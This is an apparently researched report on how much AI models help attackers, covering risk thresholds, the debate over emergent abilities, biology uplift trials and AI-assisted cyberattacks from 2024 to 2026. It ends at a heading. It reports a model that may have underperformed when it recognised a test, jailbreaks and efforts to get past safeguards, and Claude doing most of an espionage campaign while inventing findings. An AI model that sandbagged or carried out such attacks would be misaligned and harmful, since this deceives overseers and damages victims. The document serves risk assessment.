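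A weak model may even hinder its user. The simulated experts consulted by Murray and colleagues expected 2025 AI to mislead or slow the most capable state groups when they conduct espionage. This lowered several of the factors only slightly, but together the small decreases greatly reduced expected harm. To separate such effects, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the model alone and the two together. A test of the model alone cannot show how much a particular user gains from it.

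Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. The ratio is infinite for someone who can do the task only with AI, which they treat as a warning that the person has gained a new ability. A ratio can also make a small change look large. In the bottleneck example, the ratio is about 200, but the attacker's chance of success rises by less than two percentage points. Anyone judging the danger needs to know the percentage-point increase and how many people might try.

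### From advice to autonomous action

When a model only gives advice, a person still has to understand it, act on it and deal with whatever goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that the skill and availability of human operators limit attacks carried out this way, whereas a fully autonomous system could work continuously on many targets at once.

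The number of attacks an operator can run also rises faster as more of the work is automated. If a model takes over a share *a* of the working hours each attack needs, an operator with a fixed amount of time can run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many attacks. This is twice as many when the model does half the work, ten times as many at 90% and a hundred times as many at 99%. Once no step needs a person, the operator's time no longer limits the number of attacks.

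*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers began handing more of their work to AI during 2025. It contrasts a case early that year, in which a person still closely directed the AI, with an espionage campaign reported in November, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

Attackers have other limits besides time. In the nine cyberattack models built by Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed expected harm the most. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract more police attention and that attackers would run short of computers and accounts. If they are right, automation raises the number of attacks until one of these limits slows the rise.

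### Cheaper attempts

A fall in price can have a similar effect without any gain in skill. Suppose a criminal expects to make $10,000 from a successful attack and succeeds 1% of the time, so an average attempt brings in $100. If each attempt costs $120, the criminal loses money on average and has no reason to start. If the price falls by a third, to $80, each attempt is profitable on average, and the criminal has reason to make as many as possible.

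Attackers who don't care about profit still have budgets. An attacker with $1,000 and a 1% chance of success per attempt can try ten times at $100 each, which gives about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. At $10 per attempt the chance is 63%, and at $1 success is almost certain.

The price of running a model matters most when a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. It matters much less if each failure risks arrest or uses up materials that are hard to get, since a cheaper model reduces neither problem. Where price does matter, a model that was harmless at its release could become dangerous later as it gets cheaper to run.

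### One person's threshold and a population's curve

All these mechanisms can produce a sharp threshold for one person, but would-be attackers differ in skill, money and equipment, so they don't all reach it at the same time. In the CSIS commentary's analogy, each attacker stands on a ladder leading up to a gate. Some start near the top, others near the bottom, and AI adds rungs.

Suppose 1,000 people would carry out a certain attack if they could. If they need different amounts of help, and each of five model generations makes another 200 of them capable, the total rises gradually even though each person goes from unable to able in one step. A more realistic population might have a few experts and many novices, so that one generation makes 10 people capable, the next 50 and the one after that several hundred. The total would then rise gradually at first and much more steeply later.

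The smoothing disappears if all 1,000 attackers lack only the same piece of knowledge, because a model that supplies it makes them all capable at once. Even attackers with varied skills will seem to cross the threshold together if a single new generation of models improves enough to cover most of the range of skill among them.

A gradual curve would give warning, because the first people to become capable would cause some incidents before others became capable. How much warning depends on the number of attempts. Suppose an attempt's chance of success is 0.1% with one model generation, 1% with the next and 5% with the third, and each generation is in use for a year. With 10,000 attempts a year, observers would see about 10 successful attacks in the first year, 100 in the second and 500 in the third. With only 20 attempts a year, the risk would grow at the same pace but observers would get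 no useful warning, because there is an 80% chance of no successful attacks in the first two years, and the expected number in the third is one.

Early incidents also serve as a warning only if they are small. The people who need the least help are often the most skilled, and some of them could do great damage. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to compare uplift that makes many novices more capable with uplift that lets one actor carry out a very large attack. A record of minor incidents is useful for assessing the novices but may be of little use for assessing the single actor.

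### The dispute over emergent abilities

Uplift might also rise sharply if models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including an arithmetic test on which versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when performance jumped.

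Another of their examples shows the risk of reading too much into a model's failures. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google later built a much larger model, PaLM, without the changes they had proposed, and it scored above chance, so GPT-3 had failed because of its size rather than its design.

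Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), answered that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model must get every digit of a five-digit number right to receive credit, its score is roughly its accuracy per digit raised to the fifth power, as in the ten-step calculation but with five steps. Accuracy per digit can improve smoothly while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic looked gradual. They also gave the models more questions and found that the smaller ones had been scoring slightly above chance, which short tests had failed to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for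 near misses.

Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility but thought it was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because they also saw jumps in tests where the model only had to choose between categories. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported cases of emergence were probably illusions, not that emergence was impossible.

Later work has supported parts of both positions. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on a test made up of several reasoning steps. Scores were near zero for all models below a certain amount of training computation, then rose abruptly. The smaller models' results predicted the larger models' accuracy at every step except the last. The researchers attributed the jump to errors that accumulate from step to step.

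Other jumps have persisted under a different scoring rule. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes experiments by Gu and colleagues in which models that learned facts from a mixture of data showed sharp transitions even on a continuous measure of error. The survey also criticises counting wrong digits, since answering 2,724 instead of 9,724 gets only one digit wrong but is far off. However, it reports an analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of models on twelve common tests, which found no sharp transition on any of them.

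In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile some of these results. They trained hundreds of small models, identical except for their random starting points. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds of success had changed only a little. The two groups also appeared under continuous scoring, so the metric did not create them. The pattern resembles the one among attackers, where each person crosses a threshold but the total changes smoothly. However, the public usually gets only one or a few models of each generation, too few for the jumps to average out.

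*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined small models during training. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different training runs and, on average, earlier in larger models. Each skill appeared when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump gave it most of the skill immediately. The models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than the full GPT-2, so the experiments are stronger evidence that real jumps exist than that frontier models will acquire a dangerous skill this way. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

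### Smooth abilities and abrupt harm

This dispute matters less for misuse than one might expect, because successful attacks can increase abruptly even if models improve smoothly at each step. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an all-or-nothing score can make smooth progress look like a jump. For a test, that is a reason to choose a fairer score. But many attacks really are all or nothing, because someone who gets only nine of ten essential steps right does not cause a disaster.

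Limits on defenders' capacity can add to the effect. A security team that can investigate 100 alerts a day and receives 90 will keep up. If the number rises to 110, an increase of less than a quarter, the team falls behind by ten a day and has 300 unexamined alerts after a month, any of which might be serious.

Where the metric explanation is right, a developer who tests the steps of an attack separately may see a threshold approaching well before anyone completes the attack. The Korean study suggests that researchers can sometimes predict how well larger models will do at each step, even when the final result is a surprise. The misuse record consists largely of completed attacks, so it can show little change through most of the improvement. Where skills appear abruptly in the model itself, testing the steps would give less warning, and the developer would have to test each new model afresh.

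### How proposals define the level

A threshold has to be defined before anyone can use it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds based on the computing power used in training, what the model can do, a specific harmful outcome it would make possible, and an unacceptable level of risk. Risk is what people care about, but it is the hardest of these to estimate. Computing power is the easiest to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Most developers have settled on capabilities as a compromise.

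In computer security, they have mostly converged on two signs of danger: a model that greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and one that can carry out an entire attack without human help. The wording differs, as in these examples that Jackson and colleagues compiled in January 2026.

| Developer | Level at which the threshold is set | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
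| Amazon | A moderately skilled person could find valuable new software flaws and automate their use | Model overtakes user |
| OpenAI ("High") | The model removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for example by automating them from start to finish | Autonomy and bottlenecks |
| Meta | The model could take over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, quickly or for much less than criminals now charge | Autonomy and price |
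| Magic | Expert attackers could find new flaws or break critical infrastructure at a tenth of the cost or less | Price |

Magic, a small developer of coding models, is unusual in giving a number. Most other developers use words such as "meaningful", "material" or "significant", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to decide for themselves what these mean. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed setting the limit at a doubling of attackers' productivity on important tasks, but the company later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

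They criticise many thresholds for relying "solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios" with little connection to evidence of real harm. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and the ten-step example shows how its results can mislead. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of nine steps and 5% of the time at the tenth averages 81.5%, the same as a model that succeeds 81.5% of the time at every step. But the first would complete the attack 1.9% of the time and the second about 13% of the time. Murray and colleagues argue more generally that separate benchmark scores leave out how capabilities combine, as well as everything that depends on the attacker and the target.

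Thresholds also tend to be yes-or-no tests, so two models with nearly the same risk can be classed differently, one as safe and the other as dangerous. This is a reasonable way to decide when to act, since a developer has to add safeguards at some definite point, but it poorly describes a risk that may rise gradually across many attackers. Several companies have responded by setting a series of levels, with precautions that begin well before the most serious one.

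The choice of baseline can hide a rise in uplift. Jackson and colleagues object that many developers compare a new model with existing AI models rather than with what people could do without AI. If each generation makes attackers one and a half times as likely to succeed as the one before, every release may look like a modest step, but after six generations attackers are about eleven times as likely to succeed as at the start. Jackson and colleagues would instead state thresholds as probabilities of harm, calculated from the attackers, their targets and the defences as well as the model, and revise them as new evidence comes in.

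## Measured uplift in biology across model generations

Investigators know of no mass-casualty biological attack in which AI played a part. That was true when GPT-4 was the best model available and is still true at the end of 2026, so the record alone can't show whether newer models give attackers more help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of developers' danger levels, notes that researchers can correct a poor estimate of cyber risk with data on real break-ins. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no outcomes against which to test an estimate of biological risk.

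The main substitute for a record of real misuse is the uplift trial. Researchers give people a task related to making a biological weapon, let some of them use a model, restrict the others to the internet, and compare how well they do. The participants are students, contractors and scientists playing the role of attackers, and in most trials they only write a plan.

### Trials with the models of 2023

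*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which 15 teams posed as attackers and planned a biological attack. Some teams used only the internet, others also used a language model, and experts scored how viable the plans were. According to DailyAI, plans made with a model were slightly less viable, and no team produced a workable plan. A difference in viability at least this large would appear 64% of the time if the models had no effect (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the models of that generation did not measurably change the risk.

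Fifteen teams is a small sample. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* notes that the results were sensitive to who was in each team, a weakness RAND acknowledged. Mouton also warned that later models might still close the knowledge gap.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. But the biologists had a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying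 to get round its safeguards.

OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. This result depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. If researchers make 50 comparisons, two or three will probably look significant by luck at the usual 5% level. The correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 50 would have to meet a 0.1% threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made the same point, and Gary Marcus argued in a reanalysis that the correction had hidden a worrying result. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that such statistics guard against false alarms, whereas in this field missing a real danger can be much worse.

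The trial had only about 25 people in each arm, so it could detect only very large effects. The most natural reading is that GPT-4 helped a little with written answers, especially when it didn't refuse. That is a weaker case for safety than "no significant difference" suggests.

### Claude Opus 4 and the written trials of 2025

Anthropic's trials in 2025 had more serious consequences. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those with the weaker Claude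 Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

In groups this small, one or two able people can shift the average a lot. Even without a precise figure, Anthropic released Opus 4 under stronger safeguards. Its *System card* (2025), the report on tests and risks that accompanied the two models, explains that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4.

Anthropic also ran a more advanced trial, which it repeated as new models appeared. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the result for Opus 4 in May 2025 was 1.82 times the comparison score. The result for Opus 4.5 in November was 1.97 times, just below the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and more prone to critical errors. These figures come from small samples and have no published margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may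 be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

Opus 4 scored 2.53 in one Anthropic trial and 1.82 in the other. That difference is several times larger than the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 when both were tested in the same trial, so the choice of task can affect the score a great deal.

Independent researchers found large effects on written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI could choose among several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and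 colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research, novices with AI scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the scores don't show that the novices were better virologists. Assignment to work with or without AI was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between the two in a fixed order.

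The one task on which AI gave no advantage was a long virology problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People with AI scored 53%, against 58% for those without. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help because participants no longer had to find the information themselves. If so, uplift on a written task depends heavily on the information people already have.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) contains a similar result for non-experts who wrote laboratory instructions. The odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

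### The same generation in the laboratory

The largest hands-on trial of the same generation of models had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Participants spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help.

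Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly hindered or greatly helped. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds of success almost two times in three.

The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Some help is therefore likely and a very large average effect is unlikely, at least for novices using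 models from mid-2025.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why strong test scores did not carry over. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. On one task the models often gave incorrect information, and the participants could not reliably detect it. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the trial, the AI group came to see the models as less useful, whereas the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

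UK AISI is more positive about laboratory work. It reports that novices in its own studies could succeed at hard tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. However, it gives no success rate for people without a model. Heavier use may also be a result of success, since people whose work is going well may have more reason to keep asking questions. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

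The laboratory trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But it may understate the danger in other ways, because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, find skilled partners or use a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Results from 2026

Gupta and colleagues ran a trial for Amazon with an unreleased model. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 139 of its 527 participants were in the biology part. Some participants wrote an attack plan with the model from the start. Others wrote one with the internet alone, and about half of these then revised it with the model. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Specialists graded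 the plans without knowing who had used AI.

The researchers found no material uplift in biology. They counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. A smaller but real improvement could fail that test. The model did show material uplift for radiological weapons, and Amazon then retrained it and strengthened its filters. In biology, the specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the cases they assessed, but gave the plans only about a 7% chance of leading to the delivery of a weapon.

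Anthropic now relies on expert judgement and automated tests as well as trials. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic wrote that the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

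*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the higher level, but calls the evidence thin. The judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is.

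A smaller trial came from the AI company Reflection in November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how novices wrote plans with either its new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3, without knowing which they were using. Reflection concluded that neither offers material uplift. The sample was small and included a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models can also show only whether the new one helps more than the old one, so it would miss any uplift they provide equally.

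### A step, a slope or neither

Here are the main results, roughly in order of the models tested.

| Models | Trial and task | Participants | Compared with | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Mouton and colleagues, written plans | 15 teams | Internet | Slightly less viable plans | p = 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, written answers | 100 | Internet | +0.88 points out of 10 for experts, +0.25 for students | Not significant after correction |
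| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic, written plans | 8–10 per group | Internet | 2.53 times the score | Very small groups |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's advanced trial, written | Small groups | No model | 1.82 times, then 1.97, then slightly less helpful | No published intervals |
| Early to mid-2025 | Zhang and colleagues, computer-based problems | 57 | Internet | 4.16 times the odds | 2.63 to 6.87 |
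| Up to October 2025 | UK AISI, written instructions | Non-experts | Internet | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Mid-2025 | Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 | Internet | 5.2% completed, against 6.6% | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Amazon model, published July 2026 | Gupta and colleagues, written plans | 139 in biology | Internet | No material uplift | Demanding standard |
| Beam, November 2026 | Reflection, written plans | Small group | Kimi K3 | No material uplift | One significant outlier |

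Between 2023 and 2025, researchers changed almost everything else about the written trials along with the models, so newer models may not fully explain the apparent jump from little or no effect to a large one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

The uplift measurements also use different units, including odds ratios and ratios of average scores on a written plan. An odds ratio of 4.16 raises a 5% chance of success to about 18%, which is 3.6 times as likely, but it raises a 50% chance to 81%, which is 1.6 times as likely.

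A change from "not significant" to "significant" does not prove that uplift rose. The trials of 2023 models were too small to exclude a moderate benefit, so some of the apparent jump may come from better experiments. The Amazon result would also be surprising if uplift in written planning rose with each generation, unless the Amazon model was weaker or the standard was too strict for the help it gave to show in the results.

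The clearest trend is in what the models can do by themselves. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen gradually. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports about 30% for GPT-4o, 35% for Claude Opus 4, 41% for GPT-5 and 52% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. UK AISI found that models overtook biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions at the start of 2024 and continued to improve. It also reports that models first wrote feasible laboratory instructions in late 2024. Instructions that lack one essential element are not feasible, so steady progress could have made them feasible fairly suddenly. No published trial has given people the same task with models from before and after that point, so nobody knows whether the uplift to users also changed suddenly.

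The evidence therefore supports a gradual rise in models' biological knowledge and probably a substantial rise in how much they help with written work, though how the second rise unfolded across generations is unknown. Only one large trial has measured help with laboratory work, which is not enough to show a trend. To test for one, researchers would have to repeat the trial with the same tasks and similar novices, giving one group no model, another a 2025 model and a third a current model. Anthropic's trial of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 comes closest to this design, but it was small, and participants wrote a plan instead of doing laboratory work.

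### What experts expected

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also strong safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

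The experts thought that models reaching that level would raise the risk fivefold, and most expected this to happen after 2030. Tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025, before the institute published its study.

People in this field, who seem to have been too slow to expect high test scores, may also have overestimated how much a model with such scores would help a beginner in the laboratory. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI.

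The absence of an epidemic since April 2025 is very weak evidence that 1.5% was too high. If the annual risk were 1.5%, the chance of a year passing without such an epidemic would be 98.5%, compared with 99.7% if the risk were 0.3%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would need to see almost 60 years without one before considering the higher figure half as likely as the lower.

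### From inability to safeguards

In January 2024 OpenAI had a trial in which its best model gave at most mild uplift. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer confidently say that Opus 4's uplift was so limited, and it applied stronger precautions. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 that summer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

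No trial had shown a sudden jump in real danger. However, developers had relied on tests that a harmless model ought to fail, and their models had begun to pass them. Passing removes one reason to believe a model is safe, though it does not prove the model is dangerous. Trials provide better evidence, but they take long enough that newer models are released before the results appear. During the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A developer that cannot wait for such a trial has to argue that its model is safe in another way, most obviously by relying on safeguards.

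The change has not reached every model. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro remained below its danger level for biology. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5, one of its weaker models, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. Anthropic now uses safeguards to control access to its strongest models. It sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable, with strict limits on biology, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the safeguards on biology and cybersecurity make it possible to offer Fable to everyone.

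A continued absence of attacks now supports the developers' case only if capable people tried to get past the safeguards and failed. The record from before 2025 is of little use here because it mostly covers weaker models with weaker safeguards.

Safeguards alone probably don't explain the lack of attacks since then. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, although the time its experts needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Only 11% of them used Opus 4, so the figure mostly concerns models without Anthropic's newer protections. Still, useful help was available to people who wanted it, and the lack of attacks is probably partly due to the physical bottlenecks or to a shortage of people who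 tried.

Open-weight models offer a better test, because users can remove the safeguards. UK AISI estimates that the best of them are four to eight months behind the best closed models in general capability. If the same gap holds in biology, people have been able to download models comparable to Opus 4 since about the start of 2026. But less than a year has passed since then, and an attack may take many months to prepare.

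Safeguards can also change while a model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because harmful requests can look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Most of the newly allowed requests were presumably harmless. But the lack of reported misuse in the first two months is weak evidence about the more permissive system, because the original safeguards blocked almost all biology questions.

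## The cyberattack record from 2024 to 2026

Cyberattacks, unlike biological attacks, are common enough for investigators to see the misuse record change. From early 2024 to mid-2026, developers and government agencies mostly described AI as a modest help to attackers, with some serious exceptions in 2025. Attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, but the public record in Britain showed little sign of the increase for about two months.

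### Modest gains in 2024 and early 2025

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft published one of the first detailed accounts of hackers using AI models. Five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models to look up information, translate documents, correct code and draft phishing messages. OpenAI closed their accounts and judged that GPT-4 gave them only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offered. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored. In October, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted more than 20 hacking and influence operations since the start of the year and had seen no breakthrough in anyone's ability to create new malware.

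Google reached a similar conclusion about its Gemini models in January 2025. Government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had tried them. The groups worked faster and produced more, but Google saw no new capabilities.

These reports cover only the accounts that each company caught on its own service, so an attacker who downloaded an open-weight model would not appear in them. The companies were also looking mainly for novelty, so they counted greater speed and volume as a limited gain, but less than two years later the British authorities were worried about both.

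### Attacks run largely by AI in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude did much of the work of breaking in and helped decide which data to take and how much to demand.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November went further. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per target and left most of the tactical work to Claude. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Several security researchers complained that the company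 had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

If Anthropic was right, a frontier model could run most of an attack by September 2025, when the company detected the campaign. The wider record changed little for almost a year afterwards.

### A mild record up to August 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. No attacker had used the model, so Anthropic based the decision on what it could do. The restriction gave those organisations time to fix flaws in their software before similar models became common. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months, not years.

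Defenders' work changed first. Software makers issued security fixes at record rates over the summer, and by the autumn the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, were fixing more than a thousand flaws in a month. During security tests that summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These cases suggested that many real systems were easy to enter, although none of them was misuse.

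The count of attacks was much less alarming. In the year to the end of August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. A year earlier, 429 had needed support and 204 had been nationally significant. The British record therefore seems to have become milder just before attacks rose, although some of the fall may reflect how the NCSC sorts incidents.

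Most successful attacks that year still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and tricking staff. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways.

### How the rise came to light

On 21 September Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in a blog post that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker's software can usually detect at once whether a break-in has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders lack a signal that clear, and a mistake by their software can shut down the system it is protecting, so a person has to weigh each action. Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result.

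Martin (2026) reported the post on 22 September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The journalist, not the NCSC, added that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in security fixes.

Six weeks later, on 3 November, the NCSC published its annual review. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that day that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws coming to light. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned the same day of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months.

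On 24 November, Chismon and two colleagues published the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. By this dating, the rise began around the time of Chismon's September post, about two months before Horne said to expect one.

American evidence points to an even earlier start. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free tool that lets an AI model carry out the steps of a network attack. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying various attackers had used it since August, in industries from finance to healthcare. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

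The FBI widened its warning on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies now use for AI of any kind.) The warning dates campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement to "at least October 2026". It names no victims and gives no count. Earlier that week, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

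So by 22 September attackers had been using ARTEX for weeks, and by 3 November for about three months. The record lagged because a victim has to notice the break-in and report it, an agency has to gather enough reports to see a pattern, and someone has to publish the result. If the rise began in September, the NCSC announced it 8 to 12 weeks later. The annual review could not have shown the rise, because the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) and the rest of the review cover only the period up to 31 August.

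By 3 November, though, part of the evidence was already public in another country.

### Japan's breach reports

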